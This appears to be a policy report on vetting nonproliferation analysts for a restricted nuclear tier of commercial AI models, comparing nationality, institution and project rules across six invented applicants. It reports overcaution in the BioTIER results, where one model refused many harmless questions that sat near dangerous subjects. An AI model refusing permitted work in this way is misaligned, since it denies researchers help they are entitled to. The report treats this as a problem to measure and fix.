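Even without a government request, a provider that depends on federal contracts and export decisions has its own reasons to reject someone whose next paper will embarrass the administration. Anthropic's feud with President Trump in early 2026 showed how damaging a bad relationship can be. Analysts could respond by avoiding awkward subjects while their applications are pending, and nobody would know which papers they had chosen not to write.

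The best protection against national bias is to judge the task, regardless of whose programme it concerns. Detailed help with running an enrichment plant is equally useful to a proliferator whether the plant is in Iran or New Mexico. Questions about where weapons are stored or how to get past a site's guards need stricter limits because an attacker could use the answers, and those limits can also apply to every country. A provider that followed this rule would sometimes help analysts embarrass Washington, but it could at least show that it had treated those analysts like everyone else.

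### The companies' case for deciding

Providers have reasonable grounds for wanting the final say on who gets access. One is that they are legally responsible for what they do with their models. Wilful breaches of the Department of Energy's rules on nuclear assistance abroad are crimes, and Pillsbury (2026) notes that states such as New York and California have passed laws on frontier (the most advanced) models. It would be unfair to let outsiders admit a user when the provider would face any resulting prosecution.

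This justifies a right to refuse, but it also biases the provider toward refusing. If it admits a front organisation, it may face an investigation and bad publicity. If it rejects a good analyst, it usually faces no consequences, because the analyst has no legal claim and the public never hears of it. A company that responds sensibly to these incentives will reject too many people. It also answers mainly to American courts and regulators, which have little reason to care about an analyst in Jakarta.

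Companies can also act faster than treaty bodies. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty usually hold a review conference every five years and need consensus to adopt a final document. They failed to reach it in 2026. Shaw and colleagues accept that consensus diplomacy can discourage timely action on new technology. Anthropic, by contrast, aims to decide on applications for its lowest cybersecurity tier in two days.

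Speed is essential when somebody has stolen an account, since each hour may give the thief more answers. Admission is much less urgent, because an analyst who expects to use a tier for years can wait a month for a careful decision. The need for speed therefore supports letting providers suspend access at once, subject to later review, but it doesn't show that they should decide alone whom to admit. A small panel could meet every few weeks to decide admissions, so a treaty body is not the only alternative.

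The companies' strongest argument is that refusing a service is different from forbidding research. In 1979 the US government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, written from unclassified sources. Defying the order could have meant prison. An analyst whom a provider rejects can still do the research and publish the results. They can also use another company's model or a downloadable one, and Nolan describes the latest Chinese downloadable models as uncomfortably close to the best American models.

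*The Progressive*, however, could fight the order in court, and it printed the article after the government dropped the case. The rejected analyst is freer than the magazine was under the order, but has nobody to complain to. How much this matters depends on whether providers decide separately. If Anthropic refuses access and Google grants it, the analyst loses little. If every American provider consults the same government office, one objection could shut an analyst out of all the best commercial models. That would not be a ban, but the effect on a small institute might be similar.

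Access could also change what the profession studies. If analysts of Iran got much better tools than analysts of the US or Israeli arsenals, they would get results faster. Funders and students would then probably move towards research on Iran, even if nobody had forbidden research on the other arsenals.

These arguments give providers a good claim to a veto over who uses their models, but they are a much weaker defence of unexplained rejections or hidden government advice.

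### The Asilomar Process

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies has started an effort to bring more people into decisions about AI and weapons. On 8 and 9 April 2026, it held a conference called "Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares" in Pacific Grove, California. More than 100 experts attended from universities, think tanks, governments, US national laboratories and the AI industry. The conference began what the organisers call the Asilomar Process, named after the conference grounds where biologists met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

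The organisers think that developers, governments and security experts each see only part of the problem. Developers may notice a new capability first, but weapons experts can better judge whether it is dangerous. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies adds that AI companies have often not limited their own commercially valuable models, which is one reason it wants a standing forum with outside experts. Those experts could be just as useful when a company limits its models too much.

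In June the conference secretariat adopted seven principles based on the discussions. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets them out and leaves them open to refinement. The right-hand column below is this report's own application of the principles to a nuclear tier.

| Principle | What it asks for | What it could mean for a nuclear tier |
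|---|---|---|
| AI must protect human survival | AI should strengthen the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons | Weapon design stays closed to everyone |
| People must control the use of nuclear weapons | Decision-makers can review and override AI outputs, even under time pressure | Little, since analysts do not control weapons |
| AI governance must strengthen nonproliferation and stability | Safer research, and new forms of restraint between states | General support for helping analysts |
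| Developers must help to govern risks in advance | Companies assess capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as risks grow | Providers accept outside oversight of whom they admit |
| Monitoring and verification with AI must be responsible | Explainable results, known data sources, human accountability, and protection of the models used | Analysts can check the answers, and proliferators cannot use the tier to avoid detection |
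| AI governance must be globally inclusive | Everyone benefits, and limits on access go with efforts to reduce the demand for weapons | Analysts qualify in many countries |
| AI must not enable disinformation or attacks on facilities | Protection against realistic falsehoods and against physical and cyber attacks | No help with finding a site's weak points |

None of the seven principles mentions access tiers. The one on inclusion comes closest, because it refers to "measures that restrict access to dangerous capabilities". Under that principle, governments and others should pair such measures with efforts to make weapons less attractive, but it does not specify who should be exempt. A company could therefore endorse all seven principles and still admit only American analysts.

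Shaw and colleagues warn that a process shaped mainly by powerful Western states and their richest companies "would lack legitimacy" and would probably reproduce inequalities that have long weakened nuclear and biological governance. They believe that people who bear the consequences of new rules should help shape them.

They wrote this about the Asilomar Process, but it would describe a nuclear tier run by an American company with advice from Washington even better. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already treats five states differently from the rest. If only analysts in a few rich countries had the best tools, those countries could examine everyone else's programmes more closely than anyone could examine theirs. Governments that already resent the treaty's inequality would have one more reason to dismiss what the analysts found.

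So far the Asilomar Process has some of the same weakness, since an American centre organised the first conference in California. Shaw and colleagues accept that the next phase must include people from around the world and companies that do not yet see nuclear restraint as their responsibility. The James Martin Center plans a second conference for April 2027 with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The UN institute may help to attract governments that would ignore an invitation from organisers in California.

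Several leading AI companies and a number of states have endorsed the process, but they have agreed only that the talks should continue. Admission to a nuclear tier would be a useful subject for the second conference. It is narrow enough to settle, and the participants would soon learn whether the companies were willing to share a decision they now make alone.

### Possible remedies

**Published criteria** would be the easiest remedy, because each provider could adopt them without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic already lists the evidence it accepts from penetration testers. A list for nuclear researchers should also include the grounds for rejection and whether a government sees the application. The provider could publish how many applicants it rejected by region and subject, grouped so that nobody could be identified. If it turned down most people who studied allied arsenals, outsiders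 could then ask why.

Front organisations would also read any published criteria, so the criteria should favour evidence that takes years to build. The provider would still have to judge whether an applicant's work was good enough, and most disputes would be about that judgement.

An independent panel could decide who qualifies for access. The EU has a partial precedent in the Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data held by the largest online platforms. A national regulator decides whether the researchers qualify, based on checks of their affiliation, funding and data security. The platform can ask for changes to a request only on limited grounds, such as a serious security risk.

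A nuclear panel could include retired inspectors and scholars from several regions. The provider would have to agree to follow its advice or explain in writing why it had not. The panel could not authorise anything that US law forbade, and the Department of Energy would also have to agree on questions under US export rules. The profession is small, so panel members would often know the applicants or compete with them for grants, and would have to stand aside from some cases. A provider that chose and paid the members could also replace them when they became inconvenient. Fixed terms and money from several providers or foundations would help prevent this.

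A provider could hear appeals itself without anyone else's agreement, but an outside body would be more convincing. Meta set up an Oversight Board whose rulings on individual posts bind the company, although the board hears only a tiny share of the complaints it receives. A nuclear tier would have far fewer users, so an appeal body could plausibly hear every case. Suspensions should take effect before the appeal, since a thief could otherwise keep using a stolen account while the case was pending.

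An appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reason for the decision, and some reasons will come from secret intelligence. In some national-security cases, British courts use special advocates, lawyers with clearances who see the secret evidence and argue for the person affected but generally cannot discuss the evidence with that person afterwards. The US government would have to agree to a similar arrangement. A Pakistani analyst might not trust a lawyer cleared by Washington and could never check what the lawyer had seen, but this would still be better than having nobody question the evidence.

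**Shared recognition** would let an analyst approved by one provider use another provider's tier without a full new application. Small institutes would save a lot of paperwork and would not depend on a single company for approval. The providers would have to agree on common standards and have their lawyers review competition law, particularly if they also agreed on whom to turn away.

Providers should share approvals but not ordinary rejections. If they shared both, one company's mistaken rejection would count against an analyst at every other company. Sharing approvals creates a security risk, because a front organisation that deceived one reviewer could get into several companies' tiers. Each provider should therefore keep the right to refuse applicants whom another has approved, so a shared approval would speed up admission without guaranteeing it.

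The Frontier Model Forum would be a natural place to negotiate this, since its nuclear workstream already brings the leading companies together with outside nonproliferation experts. The Forum releases the workstream's material only after specialists have carefully reviewed it, because publications on nuclear threats could reveal dangerous information or attract unwanted attention.

This caution makes sense for a study of how someone might misuse a model. It should not extend to admission criteria, appeal procedures or the number of rejections, which would be of little use to a proliferator. The Forum could publish those and keep its threat studies private. Even if it did, analysts would have good reason to want someone else to write the appeal rules, because the Forum's members are the companies whose power these remedies are meant to limit.

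Accreditation by the IAEA would carry more weight abroad than approval by any company. The agency already qualifies outside laboratories in several member states to analyse samples its inspectors collect. Accrediting think tanks would be much harder, because the laboratories work for the agency, usually with their government's support, while independent analysts often criticise its member governments and sometimes the agency too. The IAEA's secretariat would need the backing of its member states, including those under investigation. Providers and the US government would then have to accept the accreditation.

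A smaller role would suit the agency better. It could vouch for its own inspectors and analysts, and perhaps for outside experts already working on its projects. This would require little new authority, but it would not help analysts who have no connection to the agency.

Professional societies could accredit some of the others. The Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, based in the United States with chapters abroad, and the European Safeguards Research and Development Association both know the technical side of safeguards well. They would have to agree to do this and develop a way to assess people who learned the field by studying satellite images or company registers. This could take years, and analysts outside North America, Europe and East Asia might still find few people who could vouch for them.

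A provider that opened a tier could publish its criteria, give written reasons for its decisions and offer an internal appeal from the first day, since none of these requires a treaty or another company's consent. Within perhaps a year, it could start an advisory panel with members from several regions, while the Asilomar participants and the professional societies worked on something more permanent. The US government could still order the provider to exclude people, and the provider can't promise to prevent that. It could commit to telling rejected analysts, wherever the law allows, that the government made the decision.

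## Who would qualify: criteria applied to six applicants

A provider that promises to publish its criteria and give written reasons still has to choose the criteria, and that choice depends on what analysts can reasonably claim from it. An analyst might claim to have a legal right to fuller help with nuclear questions, to be owed fair treatment relative to other applicants, or to deserve access because the public would benefit from the work.

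### What an analyst can claim

No law appears to give anyone a right to fuller nuclear assistance from a commercial model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects a right to civil nuclear technology, but that right belongs to states and does not oblige a software company to answer questions. Discrimination law might help some applicants, although it often covers national origin and not citizenship. In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that an employer could require US citizenship without breaking the federal ban on national-origin discrimination.

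Britain comes closest to giving researchers a legal claim to access. Its Digital Economy Act 2017 lets accredited researchers use government data with the names removed, and requires the UK Statistics Authority to publish its conditions for accreditation and its grounds for withdrawing it. The authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* consultation, open until 23 October 2026, proposes revised criteria that would let rejected researchers appeal to the authority and apply again. British researchers therefore have a claim to a known procedure, but not to the data. Nothing similar covers access to a private company's model.

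Once a provider admits some analysts, others can ask why their cases differ, which gives them a claim to fair treatment even without a statute. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes rules for data that could help AI models design dangerous viruses. It calls for criteria clear enough that similar cases get the same result, a neutral body to apply them, and guaranteed deadlines. It cites the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as a cautionary example, because the agency's committees can take months to decide who may see genetic data. Scientists have complained that some of those decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at research the agency dislikes.

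Penetration testers can already make this kind of claim because Anthropic publishes what evidence it accepts from them. A provider with no nuclear tier treats all nuclear analysts alike, so they can't make such a claim.

Only public benefit gives a provider a reason to open a tier. Berke and colleagues support this claim in their Asilomar principles, where they expect AI to improve the monitoring of peaceful nuclear activities and want its benefits to reach all of humanity. But an analyst has a strong claim to access while checking a government's plutonium figures, and a weaker one after moving on to work that public models handle well. Because the benefit comes from particular work, a provider that relies on public benefit has to assess the project as well as the person.

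### Criteria from biology and official statistics

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, presents a model for vetting users of AI tools that predict or design biological molecules and organisms. The model is based on interviews with tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts. Users face stricter requirements as a tool's risk rises. Requirements are also stricter for people who download a tool than for those who use it on the developer's computers, because the developer can monitor use on its own computers but can't take back a downloaded tool.

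| Risk of the tool | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it on the developer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

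A user might need only a working email address and a connection to a relevant institution or group to count as identifiable and legitimate. The developer could confirm a user's reason for access by checking a passport or holding a video call, then looking at publications, conferences or the employer's mission. For a specific project, it would also check funding documents or institutional support, or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

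Carter and Butchello want to balance security against equal access. They warn that tests of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to judge the evidence. If an applicant lacks the usual evidence, a developer can accept a reasonable explanation.

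A nuclear tier would resemble the right-hand column, since the provider would keep the model on its own computers. But nobody in that column has to name a project, which is too lenient for detailed questions about enrichment. A provider can end a user's access but can't take back the answers it has already given. It should therefore require users to name a project before it helps with material estimates, and be less strict about imagery and trade records.

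Some subjects should stay closed however good the applicant's evidence is. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 AI models with 542 biology questions, which 15 specialists wrote and sorted by risk. For the most dangerous subjects, such as getting round the checks on orders for synthetic DNA, it recommends that developers remove the material from training data and that models refuse everyone except researchers testing whether the removal worked. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get help with a middle group of dual-use laboratory methods, and everyone could ask about the rest.

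Marshall and colleagues think the same structure may suit other dangerous fields. In nuclear work, weapon design would be the closed subject, and material estimates would belong in the middle group. The exception for testers would cover NNSA staff and others with clearances who check that the model refuses, but not an analyst whose only qualification is a good reputation.

The results also show that such boundaries are hard to enforce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent of the questions in the two restricted groups, the highest rate of any model, but answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless questions it refused were close to dangerous subjects, as is much of a nonproliferation analyst's work. A provider would need to test its boundaries with analysts' own questions before deciding who had to apply for what access.

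Trusted research environments show how to vet projects. In these secure computer systems, approved researchers analyse sensitive data without taking it away, and staff check the results before releasing them. Many follow a framework called the Five Safes. According to *The Five Safes*, operators ask whether the project is appropriate, the people are trustworthy, the data could expose anyone, the setting limits misuse, and the results are safe to release. They have to consider the answers together. HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework*, from Britain's health-data institute, calls the five parts "adjustable controls", so a stricter setting can make up for some doubt about a person.

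Britain approves people and projects separately. The Office for National Statistics currently asks for a degree with a good deal of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research. The proposed criteria would accept two years of applied research instead, which would suit a profession people enter by many routes. Three panel members, at least one of them independent, consider each project, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*.

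Each project must also serve the public interest. Researchers can meet this test by challenging existing research or official statistics, so they need not agree with the government that supplies the data. A nuclear tier should also accept such challenges, because analysts often do their most useful work by showing that an official claim is wrong.

The proposed British criteria contain no nationality test, so an Iranian in Leeds could qualify. But users must be in the United Kingdom whenever they use the data, so even a British researcher would lose access during a week in Paris. The location rule may be reasonable for one country's records, but it would not work for a profession whose members work around the world.

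Trusted research environments protect data by keeping it inside, but a model's answer is harder to contain because the analyst can remember it. A reviewer could read each answer before the analyst does, but nobody could work through a long calculation that way. A nuclear tier would gain more from approving people and projects separately, and from limiting the workspace to the approved kind of question.

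Put together, the three frameworks suggest these criteria:

| Help requested | The person | The project | The setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, history and general explanations | No check | None needed | Public model |
| Imagery and trade investigations | Confirmed identity, with an affiliation or published work | A short description | Individual account with monitoring |
| Material estimates | The same, plus no current work for a weapons programme and a reference from someone independent | A named project that serves the public and needs this help | Workspace limited to the project |
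| Verification methods | Staff of the IAEA, a national inspectorate or a laboratory that supports them | An official task | Workspace run by the institution |
| Weapon design | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Six invented applicants

The following people do not exist, but analysts like them do.

- **A US citizen at a US university centre** has published on Iran for ten years. The application asks for access to everything in the tier and names no project.
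- **An Iranian doctoral student at a European university** wants to check estimates of Iran's enriched uranium against inspectors' reports and satellite images. The student's parents live in Iran.
- **A Pakistani IAEA inspector in Vienna** works on the file of a country in another region, and needs to know what a proposed inspection method might miss.
- **An unaffiliated satellite-image analyst in Brazil** has published some forty analyses online, corrects mistakes openly, and wants to compare construction at several suspected nuclear sites.
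- **A retired weapons scientist at an Indian think tank** wants to estimate Pakistan's plutonium production from public sources, and to work out how Pakistan could increase it.
- **A researcher at a Chinese arms-control institute** is studying how inspectors could verify a treaty that banned the production of fissile material for weapons.

A nationality rule could admit only US citizens and permanent residents or, less strictly, everyone except citizens of listed countries. A provider might borrow the list from the NIH, which has barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled data since April 2025, according to its *Implementation Update*. The NIH restriction depends on an institution's location, so a provider that applied the list to applicants' citizenship would be going further than the NIH.

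An institution rule admits people whose employer or university has a relevant mission, operates in a country the provider serves, and vouches for them. A project rule admits anyone with a confirmed identity whose project meets the criteria above, and gives them access only to what the project needs. The table does not account for US export law, which may require the Department of Energy's permission before any of the five foreign applicants gets detailed help with enrichment or reprocessing.

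| Applicant | Nationality rule | Institution rule | Project rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen, US university centre | Admitted | Admitted | Not until the applicant names a project |
| Iranian doctoral student, European university | Refused under both versions | Admitted if the university vouches | Admitted for the estimate, with supervision |
| Pakistani inspector, IAEA | Refused under the strict version, admitted under the looser one | Admitted | Admitted for the assigned file |
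| Unaffiliated image analyst, Brazil | Refused under the strict version, admitted under the looser one | Refused | Admitted for imagery |
| Retired weapons scientist, Indian think tank | Refused under the strict version, admitted under the looser one | Probably admitted | Admitted for the estimate, refused for ways to increase production |
| Researcher, Chinese arms-control institute | Refused under both versions | Refused | Good project, but providers do not serve China |

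### Where the rules go wrong

Each rule leads to a different set of decisions, and no applicant gets unconditional approval under all of them. The American analyst comes closest and is refused only for lack of a plan. The analyst is probably honest, so admitting them would be a small mistake. But a thief who took over the account would get everything in the tier, when the analyst may have needed only a tenth of it.

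The strict nationality rule's worst mistake is excluding the inspector. The IAEA already trusts this person with confidential inspection data, decides which files they work on, and can remove them from a case. A provider that refused them would gain little security and make the agency's work harder.

The looser version corrects that mistake but admits the Indian weapons scientist with no questions about the project. The country list comes from federal rules on access to Americans' sensitive data and is a poor guide to nuclear risk. It includes Cuba and Venezuela, which have no known nuclear weapons programmes, and omits India and Pakistan, which built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

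Location rules can also end work already under way. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reported that the NIH stopped ongoing projects in the listed countries as well as new ones. The Iranian student would pass a location rule while in Europe but lose access by taking a job in Tehran. That would be reasonable, because Iran's government could then put far more direct pressure on the student.

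The institution rule is most clearly wrong to exclude the Brazilian. A reviewer can learn more about this applicant from forty published analyses than from a job title. Marshall and colleagues would also exclude the Brazilian from their middle group, because they require institutional oversight. Carter and Butchello's criteria are more generous, since they let a good explanation replace an affiliation. Their approach is better for help with imagery, which is fairly harmless, but for a material estimate the Brazilian should have to find somebody to oversee the work.

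The institution rule can also grant too much access. The provider can learn little from the Indian think tank's reputation, however good, about what its retired scientist might pass on to former colleagues. Only the project rule separates the two parts of the scientist's request. An estimate of what Pakistan has already produced helps outsiders follow an arms race, but reviewers should leave out any explanation of how to produce more, because it would be just as useful to India's own programme.

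Another risk is that the scientist, after a career on secret work, could easily type an Indian secret into an American company's model. The approval should therefore limit the project to public sources, to protect both the scientist and the provider.

A project rule gets most of these cases right, but it relies on what applicants write about themselves. A front organisation could copy the Iranian student's proposal almost word for word and use a language model to improve the prose. Marshall and colleagues list the difficulty of verifying intent, as opposed to identity, among the main obstacles to tiered access in biology. Reviewers would still need an independent reference, and they would have to refuse anyone who currently works for a weapons programme, however strict the workspace.

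Reviewing every project also takes time. Suppose 1,000 analysts each submit two projects a year, and three reviewers each spend an hour on every project. That comes to 6,000 hours a year, or about four full-time staff, which a large AI company could afford. Delay is a bigger problem for the analysts. Someone who studies satellite images may need to look at a new site the day the pictures appear, and can't wait for a panel. An approval should therefore cover a country and a kind of task for a year or so, instead of a single site.

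The British practice of publishing accredited projects would need to change too. Governments could use a public list of nuclear projects to find out which of their sites somebody was studying. The provider could list each project after it ended, by which time the analyst would usually have published the results.

### Whether supervision would settle the hard cases

Britain already has a form of supervised access. People who do not yet meet the requirements for full accreditation can get provisional accreditation for three years if a fully accredited colleague at the same organisation agrees to supervise all their projects and accept responsibility if they break the rules. A nuclear version could cover one project with a fixed end date and let the supervisor read the conversations.

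Supervised access would suit the Iranian student well. A doctoral supervisor already reads the drafts and knows the thesis topic, so unrelated questions would stand out. If Iranian officials threatened the student's parents, the student could tell the supervisor, who could pause the access the same day, though supervision would not prevent the threats.

The Brazilian applicant has no colleague who could supervise, so a provider would have to accept someone from outside. A retired inspector from the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, which checks both countries' nuclear material, would be a good choice. A university centre could also supervise, but the applicant might not want a competitor to see the work. The applicant could also reasonably use the tier for imagery alone.

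Who runs the workspace also matters. An expert told Carter and Butchello that some scientists might not want to identify themselves because their research could make them targets for intimidation or funding cuts. Carter and Butchello add that some foreign users could find it difficult to join a platform run by a US national laboratory. A European or Latin American university would probably attract more applicants, although it would need money and security staff.

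Supervising the Indian scientist would be harder. Few people outside weapons laboratories could recognise what a former designer was trying to find out, and most of those who could are bound by secrecy. A co-author in another country could at least check that the scientist's questions stayed on Pakistan's past production. If nobody suitable agreed to supervise, the provider should refuse to help with the estimate. The scientist could still use the public model for most of the background.

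Software could take over part of the supervisor's job. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a training method, called GRAM, that isolates dual-use subjects within a model so that different users can have different capabilities. In one test, the researchers separated nuclear physics, virology, cybersecurity and a programming language from a model's general knowledge. That model had 800 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and the largest in the study had 5 billion, so the method may work differently in a leading commercial model. The method might help a provider keep nuclear knowledge from the general public. But nuclear physics covers far more than one student's estimate, so a person or a classifier would still have to keep approved users to their projects.

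For the Chinese researcher, the employer matters more than the supervisor. Some of China's arms-control specialists work for the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons and is on the US Entity List. A provider should refuse an applicant who works there, however good the project. A researcher at an ordinary university has a much better claim, because China is more likely to accept inspection methods that its own experts helped to develop. American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on such problems in the 1990s, until accusations of Chinese spying ended the exchange.

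Refusing this researcher may not protect much. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, refused only 5.6 per cent of their restricted biology questions. They did not test nuclear questions or check whether the answers were accurate. If Chinese models answer nuclear questions as readily, the researcher can get a lot of help at home.

US export law and the providers' ban on customers in China would still apply to supervised access. The researcher could instead work with a university abroad that had its own approval. The university would put the questions to the model and share only what both sides intended to publish, since passing on unpublished answers might count as an export. The work would be slow, and the Chinese researcher would have to trust the university's account of the model's answers.
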